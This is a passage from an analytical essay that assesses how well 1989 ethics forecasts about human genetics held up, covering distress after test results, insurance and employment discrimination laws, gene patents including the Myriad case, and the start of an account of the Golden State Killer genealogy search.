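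Their main explanation is that most genes change a person's risk of a common disease only slightly, so a test result seldom gives anyone much reason to despair. *Psychological, behavioral and social effects of disclosing Alzheimer's disease biomarkers* summarizes interviews with REVEAL participants that fit this explanation. Four of 17 people with ε4 were relieved because their risk was lower than they had expected. Six others called their results "depressing", "frightening" or "disappointing".

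Weak prediction cannot be the whole explanation, though. A Huntington's result predicts the disease with near certainty, and most people in the Canadian program coped with it. One study that Oliveri and colleagues reviewed found similar levels of distress in people with the ε4 risk variant and people with mutations that cause dementia outright. People seem to be more resilient than the forecasters assumed, even when the news is very bad.

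Because most genes have weak effects, there is also less need to attribute the ethicists' predictions of harm to hype. Parens and Appelbaum recall that geneticists in 1990 expected to find single genes with large effects on diabetes, depression and epilepsy. If the geneticists had been right, millions of people would have faced results more like those for Huntington's disease. The ethicists relied on the scientists' mistaken forecast, and the scientists had no motive to make their own field look frightening.

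### What the averages leave out

Parens and Appelbaum think researchers should keep studying psychological harm, as do several contributors to the essay collection they edited in 2019. One of their reasons is that "individuals are not averages". A study can report no overall change while a few participants do very badly. In the French heart study, people with a history of depression were more likely to be anxious years later, whatever their test result.

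The people in these studies also chose to take part. Most people at risk of Huntington's disease decide against the test, as *Quality of Life in Prodromal HD* notes, and those who take it may be more resilient. Later REVEAL trials again excluded people with severe anxiety or depression, according to *Associations between self-referral and health behavior responses to genetic risk information*. Recruitment has hardly broadened since. In *CONNECT4 APOE*, a 2026 trial comparing telephone and video disclosure, 93% of participants were white and the average participant was a college graduate. Having a choice may affect how people react to results as much as their temperament does. Patients who have many cancer genes tested at once get fewer chances to decline particular kinds of news, and *Psychosocial effects of multigene panel testing in the context of cancer genomics* (2019) describes the evidence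 on the emotional effects of such testing as conflicting.

The most worrying gap in the evidence concerns pregnancy. *Does Genetic Testing Pose Psychosocial Risks?* (Hastings Center, 2019) summarizes interviews by Allison Werner-Lin and colleagues with women who had learned that their fetus carried a variant of unknown significance. Some were anxious throughout the pregnancy and after the birth, and many saw their children as vulnerable even when the children showed no sign of a disorder. Interviews like these cannot establish how common the problem is. But the Canadian Huntington's study had already found that people with no clear answer fared worst, and an expectant mother with an uncertain result may have only weeks to decide what to do. Appelbaum also makes a fairly specific forecast about newborns in *Ethical Challenges Associated with Advances in Genetic Prediction of Neuropsychiatric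 Disorders*, arguing that a warning in the first six weeks would reach parents who are already exhausted and still bonding with the baby.

Critics of the older research also think it measured the wrong things. Appelbaum describes an experiment in which people who knew they had a risk variant for Alzheimer's did worse on memory tests than people who had the same variant but did not know it. In another, researchers told randomly chosen participants that they had a genetic predisposition to depression, and these participants became less confident that they could cope with its symptoms. Genetic explanations of obesity led people to eat more.

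These effects resemble the fatalism that bioethicists feared in 1990, and a questionnaire about anxiety would not detect them. It is much less clear whether they last or change how people live. *Integrating big data and actionable health coaching to optimize wellness* cites a meta-analysis which found that people who learned their genetic risk of obesity, heart disease, depression or diabetes did not become more fatalistic. The experiments justify further research, but they don't show the lasting and serious harm that was originally forecast.

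### The verdict, and whether counseling prevented the harm

The forecast that test results would cause lasting depression and anxiety was wrong for adults who choose a test for a common disease. It was correct for Huntington's disease, though the harm was serious for only a minority. The 1989 list named Huntington's and the problem of testing for diseases that have no treatment, but families and clinicians had already warned of the danger. There is too little evidence to judge the forecasts about stigma, fatalism or distress after prenatal and newborn tests.

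The forecast of harm may look like a false alarm only because counseling prevented the harm. Early fears about Huntington's testing led patients' groups and neurologists to write guidelines for it, and *Improving follow up after predictive testing in Huntington's disease* describes these as widely acknowledged to be vital to the test's introduction. Nobody has tested the effect of counseling by randomly assigning people at risk of Huntington's to get their results without support, which would be unethical. Counseling may well have prevented some suicides among people who took the test. If it did, the credit would belong mostly to the Huntington's community, since Wexler's own testing program began four years before the ELSI program.

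Consumer tests for common diseases offer a rough comparison with counseled testing, because companies usually sell them without involving a doctor or counselor. In a study of more than 2,000 buyers that *Integrating big data and actionable health coaching to optimize wellness* also cites, fewer than 3% reported any distress about the test. In a trial in Albu and colleagues' review, 459 healthy adults learned from either a counselor or a website about genes that could affect their children, and showed no sign of distress. These studies suggest that counseling is not the main reason ordinary results did so little harm. Most of the results were mild, however, so the studies don't show that people could safely learn of a dementia gene from a website.

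The ELSI program helped pay for evidence that its own scholars had been too pessimistic, although critics had worried that money from the genome budget would buy silence. Its grants supported REVEAL, and Eric Juengst, who had once run the program, belonged to the study group. Robert Cook-Deegan, a co-author of the REVEAL paper, also co-wrote the 2013 critique with the help of an ELSI grant. REVEAL's results did not appear until 20 years after the working group wrote its list. By then, one company had started selling APOE tests to the public and gone out of business.

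## Genetic discrimination by insurers and employers

The 1989 working group also expected people to lose jobs and insurance because of their genes. An insurer that learned of a risky gene might refuse cover or charge more for it. An employer might avoid hiring someone who seemed likely to fall ill, especially in the United States, where many employers pay their workers' medical bills through company health plans.

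The forecast was right about life insurance, at least for people at risk of a few severe disorders. There is far less evidence of discrimination by health insurers and employers, and it is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to laws the forecast helped bring about.

### From a task force to federal law

The program gave the insurance question to a task force of insurers, consumer groups and state regulators. In 1993 the task force recommended that everyone be eligible for health insurance, whatever was known about their past, present or future health. According to DeWeese's thesis on the program's influence, *The ELSI Research Program and Genetic Nondiscrimination Legislation*, the Clinton administration adopted this argument for its health care bill, which failed in Congress.

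The program then took a narrower approach, holding a workshop in July 1995 with the National Action Plan on Breast Cancer, a public-private partnership. The two groups recommended that lawmakers bar health insurers from using genetic information to deny coverage or set premiums, and from seeing it without written permission. A second workshop, in October 1996, dealt with employers.

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 was the first federal law against genetic discrimination in health insurance. It stopped group plans from excluding members because of a genetic predisposition. But insurers could still demand tests, raise the premium for a whole group because of one member's genes, and turn away people who bought insurance on their own. States filled some of the gaps. By June 2004, 41 states had laws on genetic discrimination in health insurance and 31 had laws on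 genetic discrimination in employment, according to the genome institute's fact sheet *Genetic Discrimination in Health Insurance*.

Congress considered broader bills for more than a decade before it passed the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA) in 2008. GINA forbids health insurers to use genetic information in decisions about coverage or premiums. Employers with 15 or more workers may not use it in hiring, firing or promotion, and may ask for it only in a few circumstances. The law counts family medical history as genetic information. It does not apply to life, disability or long-term care insurance. Companies selling those policies may ask for a test result and reject the applicant because of it, unless a state forbids this, as Florida does for life insurance.

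In a thesis, DeWeese concluded that the program had a "substantial impact" on the federal bills. DeWeese compared six bills from 1999 and 2000 with five prohibitions drawn from the workshops' recommendations, and found that five of the bills contained at least four of the prohibitions. DeWeese also surveyed people involved in the program or in Congress. Of the 19 who replied, 11 had worked on the bills or the recommendations, and seven of those 11 said the bills included the recommendations.

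This is weaker evidence than it looks. Almost any bill against genetic discrimination would stop insurers from denying coverage or raising premiums, whoever suggested it. Seven of the 11 had taken part in the program's own workshops, and none of the six bills passed. The most useful reply came from Representative Louise Slaughter, who reported discussing the recommendations in person and said the legislation contained all of them. She later sponsored GINA in the House. The program therefore probably helped shape GINA's contents, but there is no good evidence that Congress would have failed to act without it. In its fact sheet, the institute also credits the program's recommendations with leading "in part" to the 1996 act, but the institute is judging its own work, and the workshop on employers took place after the act passed.

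### The early case surveys

When the program began, nobody knew how often insurers or employers used genetic information. To find cases for *Discrimination as a consequence of genetic testing*, Billings, Kohn and colleagues (1992) sent 1,119 letters to genetics professionals and advertised in a scientific journal and in patients' newsletters. The 29 responses they reported described 41 possible incidents, 32 involving insurance and seven involving employment. One employer had rejected a man for carrying a gene for Gaucher disease, an inherited disorder, although being a carrier did not affect his ability to do the job.

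An appeal for cases can show that discrimination exists, but not how common it is, because nobody knows how many people saw the appeal and had nothing to report. Some respondents already had symptoms, and an insurer that rejects a sick applicant may be reacting to the illness rather than the gene. Billings and colleagues asked for larger studies but also warned of a "new social underclass" of healthy people whom institutions would treat as ill. Those colleagues included Jonathan Beckwith, the skeptic Watson had wanted in the working group.

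DeWeese summarizes two 1996 surveys with more alarming results. In the first, 455 of 917 people who were at risk of a genetic condition, or had a child with one, reported some form of discrimination. The second covered 332 members of genetic support groups. A quarter believed that an insurer had refused them or a relative life insurance because of a genetic disorder, 22% believed the same about health insurance, and 13% believed that they or a relative had lost or been denied a job because of the disorder.

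People with a grievance are more likely to answer surveys like these, and both surveys recorded what respondents believed had happened to them. Beliefs about insurers can easily be wrong. *Genetic discrimination and life insurance* (Joly, Ngueng Feze and Simard, 2013) cites a later survey that asked people for details of their refusals. Almost all the respondents described ordinary insurance practice that was not specific to genetics.

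### Employers

The best-known case against an employer concerns Burlington Northern Santa Fe, an American railway. It took blood from workers who said their jobs had given them carpal tunnel syndrome, a painful nerve condition of the wrist, and secretly had some of the samples tested for a rare genetic trait that makes nerves vulnerable to pressure. In 2001 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) sued the railway under disability law. The railway stopped testing and agreed in 2002 to pay $2.2 million, but denied that it had broken the law. The EEOC did not find that the railway had used the tests to screen anyone out of a job, and this single case is not evidence that secret testing was common among employers.

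GINA's employment rules took effect in November 2009, and complaints under them have been rare. The EEOC received 257 in fiscal year 2015, according to CBIA's *EEOC Releases 2015 Enforcement and Litigation Data*, and 209 in 2019, according to JD Supra, or 0.3% of all discrimination complaints in each year. The total roughly doubled in 2020, but the EEOC's *FY 2009 - 2022 EEOC Charge Receipts for NE* shows that 229 of that year's complaints, more than half, came from Nebraska.

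GINA complaints were about as well founded as other discrimination complaints. From 2016 to 2020, the EEOC found no reasonable cause in 54% to 71% of the GINA cases it closed, according to its *Genetic Information Non-Discrimination Act (GINA) Charge Data* (2021). Between 13% and 31% ended in a "merit resolution", meaning that the worker obtained something, for example through a settlement, or that the EEOC thought the complaint had merit. Among all discrimination complaints, 15% to 17% ended this way (EEOC, 2021).

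These counts may overstate genetic testing by employers, because a company can break the law just by asking about a parent's heart disease. They may also miss a good deal of discrimination, because a rejected applicant rarely learns the reason, and in one survey of the American public fewer than 20% had heard of GINA. The complaints therefore do not show whether the forecast about employers came true.

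### Life insurance

Life insurers had more freedom to use genetic information, and researchers have studied them more closely. Joly and colleagues reviewed 33 studies published between 1991 and 2012. Fourteen concluded that discrimination was a real concern, 16 that it happened but was rare, and three found no evidence of it. Joly and colleagues judged that only the studies of Huntington's disease gave firm evidence of a systemic problem.

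Their review is limited because it counts researchers' conclusions rather than people refused insurance, so a small survey counts as much as a large one. Most of the evidence concerns five conditions. Nobody had independently checked the reported cases in 25 of the studies, but the eight studies that did check found a real concern more often (four of the eight, compared with 10 of the 25). Insurers may also underreport their own unfavorable decisions.

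Researchers also disagree about what counts as discrimination. If a healthy person will almost certainly develop Huntington's disease, an insurer can defend a higher premium as based on an accurate estimate of the risk. Some count this as discrimination, while others count only decisions that were illegal or had no statistical basis. Insurers also fear adverse selection, in which people who know they are at high risk buy large policies at the ordinary price and other customers bear the cost. That is a reasonable argument for using genetic test results, but it confirms the forecast that insurers would want them.

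A recent survey suggests that life insurers still turn people down because of genetic test results. Cherny, Langas and colleagues (2025), in *Cardiovascular genetic counselor decision making about discussing life insurance with patients*, questioned 121 genetic counselors in five countries, and 21% said this had happened to at least one of their patients. The 21% is a share of counselors, each of whom may see hundreds of patients, so it doesn't show what share of patients were turned down.

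### Did the laws prevent the harm?

If the forecast was self-defeating, discrimination should be more common where the law left insurers free to use genetic results. Life and health insurance fit this pattern. Life insurers, which GINA does not cover, have refused people because of their genes, while there are few confirmed cases of health insurers doing so.

But life insurers also have more reason to use genetic information. A life policy can run for decades at a fixed price, so a disease that may appear in 30 years matters to the insurer. An American health insurer can usually change its premiums every year, and the customer may have moved to a competitor before falling ill. Life and health insurers would therefore differ somewhat in their use of genetic information even without any law.

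Comparing health insurers under different laws is more informative. In the late 1990s two American researchers, Mark Hall and Stephen Rich, compared states with and without laws on genetic discrimination. In both groups, they found almost no well-documented cases of health insurers using a healthy person's test results. This suggests that the state laws were not holding insurers back, although few healthy people had taken such tests by then and insurers may have expected laws to come. No one knows what insurers would have done once testing became cheap. Since 2014 the Affordable Care Act has stopped most health insurers from refusing people or charging them more because of their health, much as the 1993 task force wanted. As a result, there is no longer an unprotected group to study.

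On this evidence, the forecast was correct for life insurance and Huntington's disease. For health insurance, it seems to have been wrong up to the late 1990s and is impossible to judge for the years since. Whether employers discriminated should remain an open question. Most of the program's policy work concerned health insurance and jobs, so the laws it helped to shape did least where the harm was best documented. That choice was defensible because Americans who lost their health insurance could also lose access to medical treatment.

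### Australia's moratorium and ban

Australia tried industry self-regulation before it passed a law, and researchers followed the results. Its private health insurers cannot base prices on individual risk, so the dispute was about life insurers. An exception in the Disability Discrimination Act of 1992 allowed life insurers to use genetic results if they had statistics or other reasonable grounds to support the decision.

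*Genetic discrimination by Australian insurance companies* reports a survey of 174 people with gene variants that raise the risk of cancer. Of the 74 who had sought new insurance, 64 had difficulty getting it. Of those 64, 32 had never had cancer and had reduced their risk through regular screening or preventive surgery. Cancer organizations had recruited the participants, which probably raised the proportion reporting difficulty, but it is hard to dismiss those 32 cases as misunderstandings.

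An Australian parliamentary committee recommended in 2018 that life insurers stop using predictive genetic test results, and thought the industry had overstated the danger of adverse selection. In July 2019 the industry introduced its own moratorium. Insurers agreed not to ask for or use genetic results for policies of up to A$500,000 in death cover, with separate limits for other kinds of policy. Above those limits they could still use any result. British insurers, under an agreement with their government, could use only Huntington's results, and only for cover above £500,000. The Australian moratorium had no legal force. *Study protocol* (Tiller, McInerney-Leo and colleagues, 2021) describes a government-funded project to find out whether it worked.

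The project's consumer survey found that the moratorium had reassured few people, largely because they did not know about it. *Community concerns about genetic discrimination in life insurance persist in Australia* (Tiller, Bakshi and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 367 people who had taken a genetic test or were eligible for one. Of those who answered the question, 84% had never heard of the moratorium. Among the 54 who had, 42 said it had not influenced their decision about testing. Some people still reported trouble getting insurance.

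Participants also thought the limits were too low. One called them "tokenistic" because most people who buy such policies have mortgages larger than the limits. The limit for life cover was generous compared with the A$143,000 of cover that the typical working Australian had in 2017, but much less so for a young family with a large mortgage.

For *Uninsurable because of a genetic test* (2024), Muller, Gallacher and colleagues interviewed 27 people, mostly from the same survey. Several complained that insurers ignored what they had done to reduce their risk. One man with Lynch syndrome, which raises the risk of bowel cancer, pointed out that without the test he could have bought insurance but would have been in more danger. The interviewers gave priority to people who reported discrimination, and some of them had already called for government regulation. The interviews can show how the moratorium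 failed particular people, but they can't be used to estimate how often it failed.

The project concluded in its final report, in June 2023, that the moratorium was inadequate. The government opened a consultation that November, and Parliament passed a ban on 1 April 2026, which has been in force since 8 October. Life insurers may no longer ask for genetic results or use them against an applicant, for a policy of any size (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). The ban also covers relatives' test results and the fact that someone has considered a test. Applicants may volunteer a favorable result in writing. *Genetic testing ban for life insurers now in force* (Cueto, 2026) gives the maximum penalty as A$1.65 million, and customers can take complaints to the national financial ombudsman.

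The ban has one large gap, which is that insurers may still consider a disease that a doctor has diagnosed in the applicant or a relative. The healthy daughter of a man with Huntington's disease can keep her own test result private, but an insurer may ask about her father's illness. The government must review the ban after five years. It is too early to say whether the ban has made people more willing to take genetic tests.

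The Australian project studied a harm that was already happening and measured how well the industry's remedy worked, so it did not have to predict anything. Its findings were not the only cause of the ban, since the government was already under pressure to act, but their influence is more plausible than that of most forecasts.

### Fear of discrimination

The fear of discrimination can do harm even if no insurer discriminates. Someone who avoids a test may miss the chance to prevent a cancer, and research loses volunteers. In the study by Cherny and colleagues, 77% of counselors had at least one patient who declined testing because they were worried about life insurance, compared with 21% who had seen a refusal. American counselors were more likely than the others to have had a patient decline (83% against 63%), but about equally likely to have seen a refusal.

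Fear of discrimination usually deters fewer people from genetic testing than surveys about hypothetical tests suggest. In a 1998 American poll reported in *What Factors Impact upon a Woman's Decision to Undertake Genetic Cancer Testing?*, nearly two-thirds of 1,000 people said they would refuse a test if employers and insurers could see the result. Health professionals in Denmark, where insurers may not ask about genetic risk, reported that insurance worries prevented testing in about one case in 200. Among people who declined to join MedSeq, an American study that put genetic results in medical records, 25% gave fear of insurance discrimination as their main reason. Tiller and colleagues cite both figures in their protocol. The Danish rate might well be higher without the law, and even a low rate matters when the test can save a life.

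Some of the program's own warnings were frightening. In a 2004 fact sheet, the genome institute warned that "virtually all people are potential victims of genetic discrimination in health insurance" because everyone carries a few risky mutations. Most mutations, however, are of little use to an insurer. The press spread similar messages from other sources. CancerNetwork, for example, reported on a talk by Billings under the title *DNA Data Could Spawn Genetic Underclass, Says VA Physician*.

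Warnings can change decisions. Muller and colleagues cite a study in which people who learned about the possible consequences for life insurance were 50% less likely to go ahead with a test. The ELSI program probably added to the public's fear, but nobody has measured how much of that fear came from ELSI scholars rather than from journalists, relatives' experiences or a general distrust of insurers. Even without a federal program, families with Huntington's disease would have known that insurers might avoid them.

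The charge that ethicists exaggerated genetic harms is more serious for discrimination than for distress over test results, because an exaggerated warning about discrimination can keep people from taking a useful test. Saying nothing would not have been better, since Australian counselors had a professional duty to mention life insurance and their patients faced a real risk of being refused it. With an accurate warning, Americans would have learned that life insurers could use their test results but that, after 2008, health insurers could not.

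## Gene patents

The 1989 list includes intellectual property as one aspect of commercialization, without describing what might go wrong. Critics of gene patents soon predicted that patent owners would obstruct research, raise the price of genetic tests and keep some patients from getting tested at all. That happened with a few tests, above all Myriad Genetics' test for inherited breast cancer risk, but much less elsewhere. Patents are also the subject on which federally funded ELSI research can most clearly claim to have reached decision-makers, including the justices of the US Supreme Court.

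### What a gene patent covered

A patent lets its owner stop other people from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time. Nobody could patent a gene inside a person's body. According to SACGHS's *Gene Patents and Licensing Practices and Their Impact on Patient Access* (2010), a report by the committee that then advised the US health secretary on genetics, many patents instead covered "isolated" DNA. These were molecules that had the sequence of a human gene and had been separated from the rest of the genome. Other patents covered methods of detecting a particular sequence, or the step of linking a gene variant to a disease. Since every genetic test involves purifying DNA, the owner of such a patent could often decide which laboratories tested for the gene.

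Supporters of these patents argued that finding a gene and developing a test cost money, and that few companies would spend it if competitors could immediately copy the result. Critics replied that competitors can design alternatives to most inventions but not to a gene, because a laboratory testing a patient for a harmful mutation has to examine the gene itself.

### What the laboratories said

For *Diagnostic testing fails the test* (2002), Merz, Kriss and colleagues asked American laboratories about the test for hemochromatosis, a common inherited disease in which the body stores too much iron. Mercator Genetics spent about $10 million on the work that led to the gene's discovery, and then went out of business. The exclusive right to sell testing passed to SmithKline Beecham Clinical Laboratories. In 1998, SmithKline began asking academic laboratories for $25,000 up front and as much as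 $20 per test, and commercial laboratories for an up-front fee five to ten times as large.

Merz and colleagues interviewed staff at 119 laboratories in the summer of 1999. Thirty-one laboratories (26%) had not developed the test, and 5 (4%) had stopped offering it. Twenty-two of those 36 gave the patents as the reason, and another 10 gave them as one of several reasons. The researchers acknowledge that low demand probably also contributed, and that hindsight or the wording of the questions may have biased the answers.

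Their evidence on timing is harder to dispute. Of the 58 laboratories that offered the test, 35 had started before the first patent was issued, so they had not needed a patent to make the test worth offering. But investors might not have backed Mercator without the hope of a patent, and the gene might have taken longer to find.

In 2001 three of the same researchers, Mildred Cho, Debra Leonard and Jon Merz, helped conduct a telephone survey covering all DNA-based tests. A quarter of the 122 laboratory directors said they had stopped performing a test because of a patent or license, and 53% said they had decided not to develop one. In *Continental drift?* (2019), Liddicoat, Liddell and colleagues cite the 53% figure among the evidence that patents did harm.

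That figure counts a laboratory that gave up one test the same as a laboratory that gave up ten. Patents had kept the respondents from performing only 12 tests in total, and many laboratories performed each of them, so a patient whose local hospital gave one up may still have been able to get it elsewhere. The survey could not show how patents affected patients' access to tests, or the cost and quality of those tests. It found that 15 of the 22 relevant patents belonged to universities or research institutes and that 13 of them came from research funded by the US government.

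### Ten case studies

A group at Duke University led by Robert Cook-Deegan studied what had happened to tests for ten conditions. The outcome depended less on whether a patent existed than on what its owner did with it, as five examples from SACGHS illustrate.

| Test | What the patent owner or licensee did | Result in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Cystic fibrosis | Licensed the patent to many laboratories | More than 50 providers |
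| Huntington's disease | Neither licensed nor enforced the patent | More than 50 providers |
| Spinocerebellar ataxia, a movement disorder | Enforced exclusive rights | One provider |
| Inherited breast cancer | Enforced exclusive rights | One provider |
| Long QT syndrome, a heart disorder | Enforced exclusive rights | No test for 18 months |

The patent holder did not bring the first test to market in any of the ten cases. Other laboratories developed tests quickly, and some patent holders then used their patents to make them stop. The Duke researchers concluded that exclusive licenses did more to block competition than to encourage new tests, according to Medical Xpress' *Patents block competition, slow innovation in gene testing* (2010).

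The gap in testing for long QT syndrome may have been the most dangerous result, because the condition can kill young people without warning. GeneDx, a laboratory specializing in rare disorders, decided to offer a test in late 2000 after several people asked for one. It then received a letter ordering it to stop, according to CAP Today's *A case of limited clinical access* (2010).

The other parts of the forecast had less support. A National Research Council committee concluded in 2005 that gene patents were causing researchers few difficulties, although it worried that the number of overlapping patents would become a burden. Liddicoat and colleagues cite later studies that also found patents rarely hampered research. The 2010 report's committee was less reassured and cited a study suggesting that gene patents discouraged follow-up work.

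The evidence on prices is mixed. In *Statement of Debra Leonard, M.D., Ph.D* (2026), Leonard gives an example of a monopoly that seems to have cost patients money. Athena Diagnostics, the sole licensee for the APOE test for Alzheimer's risk, charged $195 for a test that Leonard's university laboratory had priced at $100.50. But Leonard was arguing against gene patents before a Senate committee and had good reason to choose the worst cases. ELSIhub's *Patenting and Licensing in Genomics* (2025) describes the evidence on access, cost and quality as still accumulating.

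### Myriad's monopoly

Mutations in two genes, BRCA1 and BRCA2, greatly raise a woman's risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Myriad Genetics controlled the American patents on both genes and was the only company in the country that sequenced them in full for patients. It charged about $4,000 for the test. Patients on Medicaid, which insures people on low incomes, had to pay that themselves or go without if their state's program had no contract with Myriad.

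The monopoly also prevented second opinions. A woman deciding whether to have her breasts or ovaries removed could not ask an independent laboratory to repeat the full test. Laboratories usually check their accuracy by exchanging samples and comparing results, which is impossible when only one laboratory is allowed to do the test.

Some doctors thought that the monopoly also kept them from making discoveries. CAP Today's *Friend or foe?* describes a laboratory director named Ganguly who had to stop BRCA testing. Her laboratory had once failed to find a patient's BRCA1 mutation in relatives whose illnesses suggested an inherited risk. It then sequenced BRCA2 and found a second mutation in the same family. Ganguly believed that a commercial laboratory would not have looked for it. One rare family cannot establish that, but the case illustrates how a second laboratory might find a mutation that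 another would miss.

In Australia, *Human gene patents* (Walpole, Dawkins and colleagues, 2003) warned that Myriad's license terms could stifle innovation, "particularly if other companies adopt similar business models". A few companies, such as Athena, ran similar monopolies, but the model did not spread to genetic testing as a whole.

### From research grants to the Supreme Court

NIH helped pay for the hemochromatosis survey, and Merz and colleagues presented early results to Congress in 2000 and at the ELSI program's tenth-anniversary conference in 2001. The Duke case studies came from a research center that the genome institute funded as part of its ELSI program. Both groups then found a receptive audience in the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Genetics, Health, and Society (SACGHS), one of the policy bodies set up after the ELSI working group broke up.

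The committee formed a task force on gene patents in 2006. Leonard was its first chair, Cho gave evidence to the committee, and Cook-Deegan's group wrote the case studies for it. Kathi Hanna, who had complained in the 1990s that ELSI findings had no clear route to policymakers, helped write the report. These ties made the committee unlikely to ignore the research, but it was also not the most skeptical judge of it.

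In October 2009 the committee approved six recommendations by 12 votes to one, with one abstention. The main one urged the health secretary to promote a change in the law that would protect people from patent lawsuits if they used a patented gene to test patients or do research. Patent owners would have kept their rights over treatments. Three members wrote a dissent, including Paul Billings, who had once warned of a genetic underclass in his own survey. Congress did not adopt the exemptions.

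By then the dispute had reached the courts. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Association for Molecular Pathology, a professional society of which Leonard is a past president, had organized a challenge to Myriad's patents. Liddicoat and colleagues write that the problems reported in the laboratory surveys helped motivate the challenge. Dolan and colleagues add that ELSI findings informed the committee's report, which became part of the evidence in the Supreme Court case. Cho is one of Dolan's two co-authors, so she is partly describing the influence of her own work, but the committee's acknowledgments independently confirm most of the path from the research to the court.

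The research probably contributed more to the case being brought than to its outcome. In June 2013 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Myriad's claims on isolated DNA because such DNA was not "markedly different" from what exists in nature. The same reasoning would have applied if Myriad had let everyone use its patents for free.

### What the court allowed, and what happened to testing

The decision ended American patents on DNA merely isolated from the human genome. DNA made in a laboratory remained eligible, including complementary DNA (cDNA), a copy without the stretches that a cell cuts out before it uses a gene's instructions. New sequencing techniques can also still qualify.

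In 2012, the Supreme Court ruled in *Mayo v. Prometheus* that patents can't merely apply a natural relationship by conventional methods. Lower courts have since used *Mayo* to strike down patents on diagnosing disease from genetic variants. Together, *Mayo* and the 2013 decision in *Association for Molecular Pathology v. Myriad Genetics* freed laboratories from most of the patents that had worried them.

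BRCA testing is now widely available. In July 2026, Leonard counted 263 American clinical tests that include BRCA1 and 284 that include BRCA2. By 2024 one company was telling Congress that patients could have dozens of cancer genes tested for as little as a "couple hundred dollars". On the decision's tenth anniversary, even Myriad's chief executive said he thought the court had ruled correctly.

The decision allowed competitors to sell the test, but it is unclear how much of the fall in price it caused, because sequencing became far cheaper over the same period. Competition presumably made companies pass more of that saving on to patients, though nobody can know what Myriad would have charged in 2024 if it had kept its monopoly.

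Europe is a rough comparison because isolated genes can still be patented there. Liddicoat and colleagues found that 15% of European laboratories in 2017 had refrained from performing a test because of a patent, up from 7% in a 2008 survey. Among nonprofit laboratories, the share rose from 4% to 14%. Only about a fifth of the laboratories contacted completed the survey, and some patent owners may have turned their attention to Europe after losing in the United States. European laboratories still reported much less obstruction than American ones had in 2001. Liddicoat and colleagues recommended monitoring the problem and giving public laboratories more legal help, but not copying American law.

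The 2010 committee expected patents to hold back tests that read many genes at once, because a laboratory might need a license for each gene. There was already some evidence that made this plausible. One director had told Merz and colleagues that a panel of tests for people of Ashkenazi Jewish descent cost about $100, and that roughly a fifth of that was royalties. Some laboratories were also leaving patented genes out of the results they reported. The Supreme Court then removed most of the American risk before whole-genome tests became routine, so the prediction could not be tested in the United States, and the warning may have partly helped to prevent the problem. In Europe the patents remained in force and testing grew anyway, which suggests that they would have inconvenienced laboratories but not stopped them from offering the tests.

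### The attempt to reverse the decision

The Patent Eligibility Restoration Act (PERA), a bill in Congress, would undo much of this by replacing the exceptions that judges have added to patent law with a short list written by Congress. Its supporters think the current rules drive away investment. C4IP (2026), an advocacy group chaired by two former directors of the US patent office, says companies have abandoned promising diagnostics because they could not rely on getting a patent, and that Europe, China, Japan and South Korea all protect a wider range of inventions.

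Donaldson (2026) explains in *Is the 4th Time a Charm?* that PERA would keep an "unmodified" human gene unpatentable, even when someone has isolated it. But a gene would no longer count as unmodified if someone had "purified, enriched, or otherwise altered" it, or had used it in a useful invention. Leonard objects that every genetic test purifies and enriches DNA, so the protection would mean nothing in practice. In *Questions for the Record*, Peschin (2026) told a senator that PERA would not make naturally occurring human genes patentable. That may be true of a gene in the body, but it does not answer Leonard's objection about genes processed in a laboratory.

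The full Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on the bill on July 14, 2026. Senator Thom Tillis, the bill's chief sponsor, indicated there that he was willing to change the text because of concerns about gene patents (McDermott 2026, *Tillis Signals Willingness to Tweak PERA Amid Gene Patenting Concerns*). This is the fourth Congress to consider some version of the bill, and Donaldson thought in July that the next Congress was a more realistic target for passing it. The bill was still a proposal when *PERA* (Crane 2026) discussed it on November 19. Unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

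### An unusual case

In 2013, shortly before the Supreme Court ruled, Cook-Deegan and other scholars who suspected "ELSI hype" counted the harms of gene patents among those that had been exaggerated. Cook-Deegan's own group had supplied the case studies. The scholars considered Myriad an outlier whose business practices had alienated doctors, researchers and patients. They thought the publicity had made one company's conduct look like proof of a general problem.

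This seems largely right as a description of the evidence, although the cases of long QT syndrome and spinocerebellar ataxia show that Myriad was not quite alone. It is a weaker objection to the decision itself. Lawsuits tend to come from extreme cases, because courts hear only from people a patent has actually affected. By the time the Myriad case reached the Supreme Court, only one plaintiff, the geneticist Harry Ostrer, still met that test. The justices also had to decide whether the law allowed patents on isolated DNA, which does not depend on how many owners abused their patents.

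The forecast was a hit on access to a handful of tests and mostly a false alarm on research, while the effect on prices remains undecided. The 1989 list was only a partial hit because it included "intellectual property" but not exclusive licenses, which were the main cause of trouble. The researchers who identified that cause were measuring harm that had already begun. Their evidence supported the committee's proposed exemptions, which were narrower than the court's remedy. The exemptions would have opened up testing and research without affecting patents on gene-based treatments.

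## Consumer DNA databases, police searches and data loss

Two of the best-known disputes over genetic privacy began outside the clinics and research projects that the ELSI program mostly studied. In 2018 California police identified a serial killer through genealogy websites. In 2023 a data breach exposed information about millions of customers of 23andMe, which sells DNA tests to the public. The 1989 list had included criminal justice and the control of genetic information. The program's grantees later wrote about police finding suspects through relatives' DNA, but they were mainly thinking of searches in the police's own databases.

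### How police found the Golden State Killer

The Golden State Killer murdered at least 13 people and raped dozens in California in the 1970s and 1980s. He left DNA at many crime scenes, but neither the FBI's national database nor California's contained a match, according to the Los Angeles Times (2018).

Those databases hold profiles of people who have been arrested or convicted. Each profile records the lengths of a few short, repeated stretches of DNA, which can identify a person but reveal only very close relatives, such as a parent or sibling. Consumer tests read hundreds of thousands of single-letter differences across the genome. Two people who share long stretches of DNA probably inherited them from the same ancestor, so these tests can reveal cousins who have never met.

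Barbara Rae-Venter, a retired patent lawyer who had helped adoptees to find their birth parents, taught the investigators how to use such matches. Berghaus (2026), in *Tracking Down Invisible Killers*, describes the search in a magazine article for Rae-Venter's old law school:

1. The team obtained a rape kit from a 1980 double murder. A pathologist had put a spare kit in a freezer, where it had stayed unopened for 37 years.
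2. FamilyTreeDNA, a testing company, converted the DNA into the kind of file that its customers receive.
3. The team put the file on FamilyTreeDNA's site and on GEDmatch, a free public site where people compare results from different companies. Thousands of users shared some DNA with the killer, but the useful matches were only third and fourth cousins.
4. Rae-Venter uploaded the file to a third site, MyHeritage, and found a second cousin. Second cousins share a pair of great-grandparents.
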